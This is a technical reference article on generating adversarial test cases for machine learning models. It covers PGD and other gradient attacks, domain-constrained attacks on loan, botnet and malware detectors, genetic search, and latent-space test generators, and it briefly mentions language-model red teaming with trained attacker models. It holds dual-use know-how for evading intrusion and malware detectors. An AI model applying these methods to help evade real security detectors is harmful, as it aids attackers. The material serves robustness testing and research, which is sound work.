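# Generating adversarial test cases for machine learning models in specific domains

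## What adversarial test cases are and how their cost is counted

An adversarial test case is an input chosen to make a machine learning model fail, together with a way to tell whether the model's output is acceptable. The model may sort network connections into harmless and hostile ones, score loan applications, steer a car or answer clinical questions. Developers normally check a model on examples held back from its training data, which gives a good estimate of how often it errs on ordinary inputs but a poor estimate of how it behaves on rare or hostile ones. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for failures. The model under test is the system being tested, whether that is a bare model or an application built on one.

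Making a model fail is fairly easy, but it is much harder to make it fail on an input that could really occur and for which someone knows the correct output. For example, if a bank's systems block negative payments, the bank learns nothing from its fraud detector's error on a payment of minus three euros.

By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters that had learned from examples, but most modern methods descend from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images with changes almost too small to see that caused a network to mislabel them. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied ideas from software engineering. They ran several networks built for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign of error. They also searched for inputs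 that activated more of the networks' internal units, and found an average of one failing input per second on a laptop. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write questions for another while a classifier graded the replies. They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs that work, and several groups developed this approach further in 2025 and 2026. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a number of these projects and add their own, which alternates between training an attacking model and a defending one.

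### The gradient and the basic attack

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ, that turns an input x, also a list of numbers, into an output. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong that output is when the right answer is y. For a classifier, the loss is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter or input number increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to change the parameters and lower the loss while the input stays fixed, whereas an attack uses it to change the input and raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed.

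In the image literature, an adversarial example is an input x′ that the model gets wrong and that lies within a small distance ε of a real input x. The distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one can often be found in a single step, by computing the gradient of the loss and moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known picture, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. They explained that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across pixels. Suppose a unit in the network sums 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size 0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 10.5, though no single pixel has visibly changed.

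Random noise does not have this effect, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labeled about half of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, designed for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

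x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Take a pixel with the value 0.50, a limit ε of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. Three steps upward bring it to 0.53. A fourth would make it 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. All the other pixels move at the same time, and since the slopes change as they move, the attack recomputes the gradient before every step. Testers usually run PGD several times from random starting points inside the region and keep the worst result.

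Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few steps, and that 100,000 restarts around the same image ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may still exist, but the restarts did not find any.

PGD needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals and gradients. A tester with black-box access sees only the outputs. That tester can send in many slightly different inputs and keep the changes that push the model toward an error, or can attack a substitute model and try the results on the real one. The results often carry over. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered images misled networks trained on different data. Some models, including those built from decision trees, have no usable gradient even with white-box access.

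### Why a small change suits a photograph and not a loan form

In image testing, staying within a small region around the original keeps the input valid and preserves its correct label. A photograph of a cat with every pixel value shifted by one per cent is still a photograph of a cat. The tester can therefore reuse the original label as the oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct, with no extra work.

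On a loan form, a small change to the input can still make it invalid or change the correct answer. An age of 34.6 may be close to 34, but the form takes only whole numbers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a total-debt field that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attack that changes the three fields separately breaks the sum. The review's other example is changing "employed" to "unemployed". This alters a single field, which by one common measure is the smallest change possible, but the correct answer may now be to refuse the loan, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

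Rules that every real input obeys are domain constraints, and some of them tie several fields together in ways that no small independent change will respect. The monthly instalment I on a loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the amount rises by 1%, the instalment must rise to $335.46. A record with the new amount and the old instalment describes a loan that no lender could have written.

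*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary PGD on 4,000 loan applications and on 389 records of traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attack reversed the model's decision on 22.2% of the applications and on all of the botnet records. None of the altered records satisfied the domain constraints, so judging the botnet test by its success rate alone would have been misleading.

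Program files add a further difficulty because a malware detector receives a vector of numbers computed from the program, not the program itself. These numbers may record how many outside functions the program imports and whether certain functions are among them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. The computation generally cannot be reversed, because many programs can share one vector, some vectors match no program, and no gradient leads from the vector back to the code. PGD may therefore produce a vector that the detector would classify as harmless but for which no one can build a matching file.

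The alternative is to change the program and recompute its feature vector. The changes must be ones that software can make automatically, and the altered program must still do its job, look plausible to an analyst and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. Code added to shift one feature also tends to shift others. Pierazzi and colleagues handled all of this for Android apps in an average of a few minutes per app.

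Altering an image can also make it invalid or change its correct label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the domain, so a picture of a car is not a valid input for a classifier of animals. (For tables and programs, it makes sense to add that the input could occur in practice.) They ran five test generators and had 220 crowd workers label the results. Among the valid images, slight pixel noise preserved the original label in 99% of handwritten digits but only 50% of small, blurry photographs of house numbers. Another generator, Sinvad, alters images through a generative network rather than pixel by pixel. People accepted 90% of its house-number images as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. The rest showed a different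 number, so the classifier was right to drop the original label.

### Cost per useful test

Success rates therefore say little about what a method is worth. The bookkeeping used throughout this reference is its own, and deliberately simple:

cost per useful test = c / (p × v × u)

Here c is the cost of generating, running and judging one candidate input, and p is the share of candidates on which the model appears to fail. v is the share of those apparent failures that are real errors on valid inputs, and u is the share of those real errors that do not repeat a failure the tester already has.

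If c = $0.01, p = 0.2, v = 0.5 and u = 0.1, a thousand candidates cost $10. The model appears to fail on 200 of them, 100 of those failures are real, and 10 of the real ones are new. Each useful test therefore costs $1.00, a hundred times the price of a candidate.

Judging can easily cost far more than everything else. If a specialist's time costs $2 per apparent failure, judging adds an average of $0.40 to each candidate in the example and raises the cost of a useful test to $41. The cost of one-off work, such as writing down the rules of a domain, also belongs in c, divided among all the candidates it serves. As the collection of known failures grows, u falls, so the last tests in a long run cost more than the first.

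The value of c can differ greatly between methods. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed attacks on a malware detector. PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which modifies the actual program file, took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. On running time alone, PGD would still produce useful candidates faster than AIMED even if its candidates were useful only a ten-thousandth as often. It loses this advantage when v is zero, as it was for the loan and botnet records.

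A method can also raise p while making the other terms worse. Suppose training the generator raises p in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.8, but the generator now repeats itself and u drops from 0.1 to 0.02. The cost per useful test rises from $1.00 to $1.25, not counting the cost of training.

Perez and colleagues saw something similar. Half a million questions sampled from an untuned language model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The published figures don't settle which method produced more useful tests, because the answer depends on how repeated questions are counted. If all the "invisible" questions count as one test and every other question counts as new, reinforcement learning still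 does better, with roughly 9 useful tests per hundred candidates against at most 4 for plain sampling. If the remaining 22% also repeat one another, which seems likely because the same reward shaped them, plain sampling could do better.

The narrowing persists in newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model in three separate runs and found that its attacks kept only 0.61 to 0.63 of the untrained model's spread, while their success rate kept improving. Spread differs from u because it measures how different the attacks are, not how many distinct failures they expose, but a drop this large is a warning that u may have fallen too.

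For v, the clearest recent case comes from network security. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested an intrusion detector on 1,000 connection records with a black-box attack designed for images. Left unconstrained, the attack changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions. A version that forced the results back into legal values changed 42.9%, in almost the same running time. The higher figure is the worthless one. The unconstrained attack had put numbers as large as 247,739 into columns that may hold only 0 or 1, and once the researchers discounted examples for being invalid or too far from the original, its rate fell to 0.12%. The constrained version lost nothing. (The 0.12% is a weighting and not a count of valid records, since the discount can never reach zero.)

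Invalid tests can also make a model look more robust than it is. With the discount applied, the detector's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 under the unconstrained attacks but 13 under methods designed for tabular data. Most of that drop came from A2PM, a method that follows the patterns in the data. It changed 89.2% of predictions in 0.17 seconds, while the image attack took more than three minutes. On these numbers, A2PM is better on c, p and v. Its v may be overstated, though, because the validity check covered the format of the columns and the distance moved, but not whether an altered record still described the same kind of traffic. The detector used only four features, and A2PM could change both the protocol and the connection state.

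## Writing domain rules into the search

A check on column formats catches the value 247,739 in a column meant for 0 or 1, but not a record whose byte total is inconsistent with its number of connections. To exclude such records, a tester has to specify how the fields depend on one another and constrain the attack to follow those rules. Many attacks can satisfy the rules, and many can fool the model, but producing a record that does both is much harder.

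### From a domain to a list of rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a domain with four kinds of rule. Some features are fixed because whoever submits the input cannot control them. For example, an applicant cannot edit the risk grade that a bank has assigned. Features also have bounds and types, so a count must be a whole number and a category must come from a list. The fourth kind of rule relates several features to each other. A linear relation uses only sums and fixed multiples, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the web address containing it. A relation that multiplies or divides one feature by another is non-linear, like the formula for a loan instalment.

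In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues devised a small language for such rules, with arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and list membership. Rules can also refer to values in the original record, for example "the number of connections may not fall below the original number". The number of relations they found varied greatly between datasets. Their loan data had 47 features, 19 of them fixed, and ten relations, while their botnet data had 756 features and 360 relations. For a malware detector with 24,222 features they found only seven relations, probably because such rules are hard to find and not because a program's features can vary freely.

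With the rules in hand, the tester's problem is to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to H(x′) ≠ H(x), x′ ⊨ Ω, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every fixed feature i

where x is the original record, x′ the altered one, H the model's decision and Ω the list of rules. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, the tester wants the smallest change that flips the decision while every rule holds. Most methods settle for any such change within a distance ε.

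The value of ε limits which changes a test can make. The 2021 tests scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, measured straight-line distance, and allowed a maximum distance of 0.2 for loans and 4.0 for botnet traffic. Flipping a single yes/no field moves a record by 1, so the loan tests could not flip one. A loan model could therefore score well on them and still be badly wrong about applicants who differ in such a field.

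### One step on a traffic record

Suppose a record describes 10 connections that average 500 bytes each, for a total of 5,000 bytes. The rule is

total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

An ordinary gradient step changes the three numbers separately, so it might produce 10.3 connections, 490 bytes per connection and a total of 5,200 bytes. The number of connections must be whole, and the total is also wrong, since 10.3 × 490 is 5,047.

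A repair sets some fields first and computes the others from them. Rounding the count to 10 and keeping the average of 490 gives a total of 4,900. The fields are now consistent, but the attacker may still be unable to produce the record. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) assumes that an attacker can add traffic but not remove any, because the malware has to keep working. Under that assumption, a total of 4,900 bytes is impossible because the original connections already carry 5,000. Rounding the count up to 11 gives 11 × 490 = 5,390 bytes, which the attacker can produce by leaving the ten connections unchanged and adding an eleventh of 390 bytes.

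The tester must then run the detector again, because the gradient step targeted a total of 5,200 and the detector may classify 5,390 correctly.

This last check usually fails when the repair comes only at the end. Chernikova and Oprea ran a gradient attack from image research against a detector of malicious web domains. It fooled the detector on 98% of records but broke the relations between features. When they kept one leading feature in each related group and recomputed the rest, only 2 of 412 records still fooled the detector. Simonetto and colleagues similarly passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver to find the nearest record that satisfied the rules. On the botnet data, the solver found a valid record every time, but the detector classified them all correctly. This is probably because an attack designed without the rules gets much of its effect from breaking them, so the repair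 removes that effect.

### Keeping the rules during a gradient attack

Constrained PGD, or C-PGD, is the 2021 group's attempt to build the rules into the attack itself. It turns every rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation:

- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b)
- a = b becomes |a − b|
- two rules joined by "and" add their penalties
- two rules joined by "or" count only the smaller penalty

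The unrepaired traffic record above would have a penalty of 153, before scaling, for its wrong total. Each step of the attack aims to increase the model's loss minus the sum of all penalties, so the attack makes somewhat less progress towards an error but stays closer to the rules. A separate repair function handles rules whose penalties have no useful gradient.

On the loan data, C-PGD found valid records for 61.68% of applications and records that fooled the model for 22.03%, but records that met both conditions for only 9.85%. On the botnet data, it found no valid records. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relations, because each adds its own gradient and some of these gradients point in opposite directions. Doubling the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate on loans to only 10.75%.

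FENCE is stricter and never leaves the valid region. The tester first sorts related features into families and picks a representative for each. The botnet detector counts traffic separately on 17 network ports, so each port's features form a family, with the number of packets sent as the representative. At each step, the attack finds the changeable feature with the steepest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the representative and recomputes the family's byte totals, durations, minimums and maximums to match. If the record is now too far from the original, the attack halves the change and tries again. It stops when the detector's decision flips.

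This attack worked on 99% of the botnet records at the larger distances. In one case it added 12 connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The log entry for such a connection shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, under the 1,500-byte limit, and its total of 112,404 bytes is exactly 87 × 1,292. Anyone who controls an infected machine could generate that traffic.

FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of records against the detector of malicious domains, changing four features on average. A version that picked features at random succeeded on 91.7%, so using the gradient to choose features added little on that task. Random choices did poorly against the botnet detector, however.

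This approach is laborious because someone has to define the families, the representatives and the recomputation for each new domain. Chernikova and Oprea describe their update functions as reusable, but Simonetto and colleagues found the published code too closely tied to botnet traffic to use elsewhere.

### Genetic search and the bank

Banks often prefer forests of decision trees because staff can inspect how they reach a decision, but these forests offer no gradient to follow. In 2020, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues worked with the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg on *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. The bank used a forest of 500 trees to decide whether customers could overdraw their accounts, and the forest had processed more than 400,000 requests. An attacker could influence 16 of the model's 46 features.

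The researchers began with three generic attacks. One was designed for decision trees, and the other two, PGD and CW2, attacked a neural network trained to imitate the forest. The tree attack produced misclassified applications from 74.86% of starting points, PGD from 17.30% and CW2 from 80.00%, but all of these applications broke the bank's rules. The researchers then rewrote the tree attack to take the rules into account. The rewritten attack produced valid applications from 0.20% of starting points, and none of those applications changed the decision.

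Their own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 40 altered versions of one application, combines pairs of them, makes random changes and retains the versions with better scores. The score is a weighted sum of rule violations (weight 1,000), the size of the overdraft (100), the model's probability of refusal (2) and the distance from the original application (1). CoEvA2 needs the model's probability of refusal but no gradient.

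CoEvA2 started from 4,000 applications that the model had correctly rejected and found valid altered versions that the model accepted for 8.45% of them, counting only overdrafts of more than 1,000 currency units. When the researchers removed the distance term, the method found no valid applications, even though that term had the smallest weight. The original application obeys every rule, so staying close to it makes the rules much easier to satisfy.

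The 4,000 searches took about 24 days on six processor cores, or 8.6 minutes per request and roughly 1.7 hours for each request that yielded a failure. The bank received more than 13,000 failing applications, but they came from only about 340 requests, so many are probably variations on each other and there are far fewer distinct failures. The search may also have run much longer than it needed to, because it had usually satisfied the rules and reached the maximum overdraft within the first 200 of its 10,000 rounds.

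Simonetto and colleagues developed this into MoEvA2, which doesn't require choosing weights. It scores each version separately on the model's probability, the distance and the total penalty for broken rules. A version ranks in the top group if no other is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The search also starts from copies of the original record, which are valid by definition, whereas CoEvA2 started from random values.

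MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of loan applications and 100% of botnet records against the same two neural networks on which C-PGD had succeeded 9.85% and 0% of the time. Its success rates against forests were lower, at 41.51% on loans and 5.41% on botnet traffic. Against the botnet neural network, its success rate rose from 12.92% after 100 rounds of search to 99.48% after 500.

### A cheap attack first, then a costly one

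Much of that search is wasted on records that a faster method could have handled. The 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues therefore runs in two stages, starting with an improved version of C-PGD. This version shortens its steps when the loss stops rising and carries over part of each move into the next. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it also applies any rule of the form "feature = formula" by overwriting the feature with the formula's value, as in the repair of the traffic record, so the next gradient is computed on the repaired record.

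MoEvA2 then attacks the records on which the gradient attack failed. The researchers tested this combination on 20 pairings of dataset and neural network. One dataset covers intensive-care patients, whose survival the network had to predict. The table shows five of the pairings. Each cell gives the share of attacked records that the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure.

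| Data and network | Before attack | Gradient attack alone | MoEvA2 alone | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% in 1 s | 18.2% in 75 s | 8.9% in 17 s |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% in 1 s | 0.8% in 50 s | 0.0% in 10 s |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% in 5 s | 13.9% in 77 s | 5.3% in 25 s |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% in 4 s | 40.8% in 107 s | 40.8% in 116 s |
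| Botnet traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% in 4 s | 95.3% in 98 s | 95.3% in 110 s |

A simple estimate shows when the first stage is worth running. Let g be the time the gradient attack takes on a set of records, s the share of records it settles, and m the time the genetic search would take on the whole set. The two stages together take about

g + (1 − s) × m

This is less than m whenever s is greater than g/m. With g at 4 seconds and m at 107, the gradient attack has to settle only about 4% of the records to pay for itself. On the botnet data it settled none and merely added to the bill. (The estimate is a little optimistic. For the phishing addresses it gives 10 seconds, and the real run took 17.)

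The botnet results also depend heavily on how many rounds the search runs. After the standard 100 rounds, an RLN model still classified 94.0% of the records correctly. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have reported that the model was robust. TabTransformer withstood even 1,000 rounds. It may be robust to changes of this size, or a different kind of search may be needed to find its errors.

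### Mining the rules from the data

All these methods need a person to supply the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically with a tool that database researchers built to find constraints in tables. The tool looks for conditions that should never occur together. For example, if all of a web page's links are empty, 20% of them cannot lead to other sites. Real data contain mistakes, so the tool keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violate it.

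Mined rules may reject real records or accept impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on records from a bank's marketing campaign. They made impossible records by altering real ones to break one of four hand-written rules. One of these rules was that a customer the bank had never contacted before must have "unknown" as the result of the previous campaign. The last row of the table comes from an older method, Valiant's algorithm, which keeps only rules that every training record obeys.

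| Source of rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tool, short list | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Database tool, chosen list | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Database tool, long list | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The attack starts with a version of PGD adapted to tables. It scales each step to the range of the column, rounds whole-number features and switches a category when the accumulated gradient favours another one. The attack repeats this process many times, each time freezing the feature whose change contributed least. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the record until it satisfies the mined rules, letting as few features as possible change and never more than half.

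Repair at the end had failed almost completely in the earlier studies. It works better in CaFA because the attack alters few features, typically 15% to 30% of them, and so breaks fewer rules. CaFA found more valid failures than C-PGD or MoEvA2 on all three datasets tested, when every attack could use the mined rules. It ran about as fast as plain PGD. The comparison somewhat favours CaFA, since its own mined rules also determined which records counted as valid.

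The mined rules did not help in a small test on real websites. The researchers took 11 phishing pages that a detector had caught and tried to edit each one by hand to match the features that the attack proposed. They got about 55% of the pages past the detector, with or without the mined rules. The rules captured crude facts, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed the finer dependencies between different kinds of link. The edits were feasible because the attack changed few features.

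### Changing the real object

Editing pages by hand to match a list of numbers is slow and sometimes impossible. A problem-space attack changes the real object from the start, within the four limits that Pierazzi and colleagues set. For a phishing page, this means software must make the edits, the page must still collect passwords, it must not look odd to a visitor, and no edit may depend on something the system strips out before the detector runs, such as an invisible link.

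Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Each piece brings all its features with it, so the researchers had to judge it by its total effect on the detector.

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a general tool for such attacks. The tool searches a graph in which each node is a version of the object and each edge is a permitted transformation. It starts at the original object and applies transformations until the model makes an error. The user chooses the transformations, the search strategy and a way of scoring each version, and can add rules and dependencies that the tool enforces during the search.

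A tester can score a version by running the model and seeing how close it is to an error. Or the tester can compute a target vector with an ordinary attack such as PGD, then measure how near the object's features are to it. This second method lets the tester reuse attacks from image research without turning a vector back into an object, but it may lead the search towards a target that no real object can reach.

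Trying every transformation at every step quickly takes too much computation. An earlier graph method by Kulynych and colleagues finds the shortest sequence of transformations, provided certain assumptions hold. URET can predict which transformation is likely to help instead of trying them all, which saves time but lowers the success rate. Speed matters for problem-space attacks because they can be thousands of times slower than attacks on feature vectors. Feature-space attacks are still useful as a first screen. Every real object has a feature vector, so if no permitted vector fools the model, no real object will either.

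### Incomplete rules and protective rules

That argument assumes the rule list is correct, but rule lists seldom are. A missing rule lets impossible inputs through, and a false rule excludes valid inputs on which the model may fail. The 2021 loan tests almost inevitably contain false rules, because Simonetto and colleagues set the bounds for each feature at the smallest and largest values in the training data. A genuine application for a loan slightly larger than any in that data would count as invalid. Rules learned from data have the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules from training data and checked them against unseen real records. The rules wrongly rejected 1.7% of network records and 0.45% of phishing pages.

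Missing rules probably spoil more of an attack's results than you would expect from their number. The 5,000 mined rules in the table above missed a quarter of the broken bank records, but the researchers had broken those records at random. An attack searches for inputs where the model's loss is highest, and if the rules have a gap there, a large share of its results can come from one missing rule. Because those failures share a cause, an expert who looks at a sample of them will soon see the gap and can add the rule. Staff at the bank in Luxembourg checked many of CoEvA2's applications in this way.

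Sheatsley and colleagues raise a different objection, that domain rules may themselves protect a model. They found that up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the learned rules. After they forced the examples to comply, the model's accuracy recovered by as much as 34%. They describe valid inputs as islands, each with little room for changes, and conclude that studies that leave out domain rules overstate the danger.

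Domain rules only remove options from an attacker, so a perfect attack could never do better with them than without them. But the measured protection also depends on how good the attack is. Sheatsley and colleagues counted an example as correctly classified if their solver could not repair it, and on the phishing data the solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's examples. Some of the recovered accuracy therefore reflects the limits of the solver. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same phishing data, with rules from the same algorithm, and reached an attack success rate of 87.6%, compared with at most 60.0% in the original study. Against the botnet network of 2021, which had 360 relations, C-PGD never succeeded, but MoEvA2 later succeeded on every record.

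Simonetto and colleagues tried to strengthen models by adding rules. They gave each model new yes/no features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features was above its average, and required every altered record to keep these consistent. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network. The new rules exclude no real input, because the system computes the new features from the old ones, so they are always consistent. The drop must come either from retraining the model or from the extra rules making the search harder. If the search is the cause, an attack that recomputes those features after each change should recover much of the lost success rate.

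## Generating inputs from a model of the domain

Someone who knows lending can write down the rules of a loan record, but nobody can do that for a photograph. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256^784 forms. Almost all of those images look like static. A tester can avoid the static by making only small changes to real images, but the resulting inputs never differ much from the ones the tester already has.

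The alternative is to search a compact description of the domain. A handwritten digit can be described as a few curves, and a road as a line through ten or so points. The search changes the description, and software turns it into a full picture or road for the model under test. A person can build the description by hand or learn it with a generative model, which is a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data.

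### Altering the pixels

The older tools do without any description. DeepXplore, the 2017 tool by Pei and colleagues, starts from an unlabelled image that several networks classify alike. It picks one of the networks at random and changes the pixels to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

where c is the class on which the networks agreed and F_j(x)[c] is the chosen network's confidence in that class. The sum covers the other networks, f_n(x) is the output of an internal unit that no test has activated yet, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Following the gradient of this expression pushes the chosen network away from the shared answer while the others keep giving it.

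Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to keep the images realistic. One setting only brightens or darkens the whole image, another covers a single rectangle, and a third adds small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network. It adds noise too faint to change what the image shows and counts any change in the network's prediction as an error. On the same six networks, DLFuzz made changes about 90% smaller than DeepXplore's and took 20% less time per failing input on average, though it was slower on the largest network. The researchers looked at all 366 failing images and found none whose content had changed.

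Both tools produce images that stay close to the starting image. They can add noise or shade to a five but can't draw a five with a longer tail. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary use, where similar damage to an image would be rare unless the camera was faulty.

### Altering a hand-built model

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that changes the shape of digits. It represents each digit as a set of Bézier curves, smooth segments whose shape depends on a start point, an end point and two control points. Moving one point bends the stroke, and graphics software then converts the drawing back into pixels. To test a steering network, the tool represents a road by the control points of its centre line, and a driving simulator builds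 the road. If a change makes the road cross itself or leave the map, the tool tries another change.

DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. Each input has a margin, which is negative when the model fails. For a digit, the margin is the model's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other, so confidences of 0.48 and 0.45 give a margin of 0.03. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre. DeepJanus tries to minimise the product of the two margins, because the product is negative when the model fails on exactly one of the pair.

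The search also rewards pairs whose two members are close to each other and that are far from any pair in the archive, which stores earlier finds. A new pair that closely resembles an archived pair replaces it only if the new pair's members are closer together.

Riccio and Tonella ran the tool on a good and a deliberately poor version of each model. The good digit classifier correctly classified 99.11% of ordinary test images, and the poor one 84.34%. Crowd workers recognised the intended digit in 69 of 90 images that the good classifier misclassified and in 82 of 90 that the poor one misclassified.

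The roads showed a larger difference. A road counted as valid if its bends were no tighter than American design guidelines allow, which is a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the good system failed was valid, and it met the limit by less than five inches. For the poor system, 56 of 229 were valid. So v in the cost formula was 24% for the poor model and under 1% for the good one, with the same generator. A tester who reuses v from an old model will underestimate the cost of testing a better one.

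The method depends on a good description of the inputs. When Riccio and Tonella later applied the outlines to photographs of house numbers, the tool produced black-and-white shapes that looked little like the originals. For photographs of everyday objects, they found no description that worked.

### Searching a latent space

When nobody can write a description of the domain, a generative model can learn one. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network turns an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder network turns such a vector back into an image. Training rewards accurate copies and keeps the vectors close to a bell curve around zero, so a vector drawn at random from that curve usually decodes into a plausible image.

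Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, built a genetic search on this idea:

1. Encode a real image, for example of a four.
2. Create a population of vectors by adding random noise to the result.
3. Decode each vector and run the model under test on the image.
4. Give an infinite score to any image that the model still calls a four. Score the others by their distance from the original in latent space.
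5. Combine parts of the vectors with the lowest scores, add a little noise and return to step 3.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers (Sinvad used 400 for digits) and the original image, a four, is at (0.4, −1.0). The model still classifies the image at (0.9, −0.2) as a four, so that image's score is infinite. It classifies the images at (1.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.9) as nines, and their distances from the original are 1.42 and 1.92. Combining the first number of (0.7, 0.9) with the second number of (1.3, 0.1) gives (0.7, 0.1), at a distance of 1.14. If the model also classifies that image as a nine, it becomes the best candidate so far. The procedure needs only black-box access because it uses only the model's predictions.

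Kang and colleagues also ran a simpler search from random starting points, once on pixels and once on latent vectors. The results scored equally well, but the pixel search produced static and the latent search produced something like a digit.

The weak point of this approach is that a generated image may not have a clear correct label. A search for the nearest misclassified image leads to the region where fours turn into nines, where people can't reliably tell the two apart either. One of the images that Kang and colleagues published could be read as either digit.

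Such images can still be informative in large numbers. Kang and colleagues counted how often the search turned one class into another. When they swapped the labels of a growing share of the zeros and ones in the training data, this count rose well before the classifier's error rate on ordinary test images did.

Byun and colleagues tried to set the label in advance by giving it to the decoder as a second input. If the tester asks for a four and the model classifies the result as a nine, the test counts as a failure. Their search favours images the model is uncertain about, but it also favours latent vectors near the centre. On a two-dimensional bell curve, the point (1, 1) is about 3,000 times as likely as (3, 3), and the decoder has had little training on points that far out. The label may still be wrong, because a person may see something other than what the decoder was supposed to draw.

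### How 220 people judged five generators

Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often that happens. They compared the four tools above with a fifth, Feature Perturbations, which alters the first layers of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell the generated images from real ones. Each tool produced 100 failing images per digit task, starting from a five, and 20 failing photographs, starting from a pizza. Two people judged each image.

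The first figure in the table is the share of images that people judged valid. The second is the share of those valid images that still showed a five or a pizza.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
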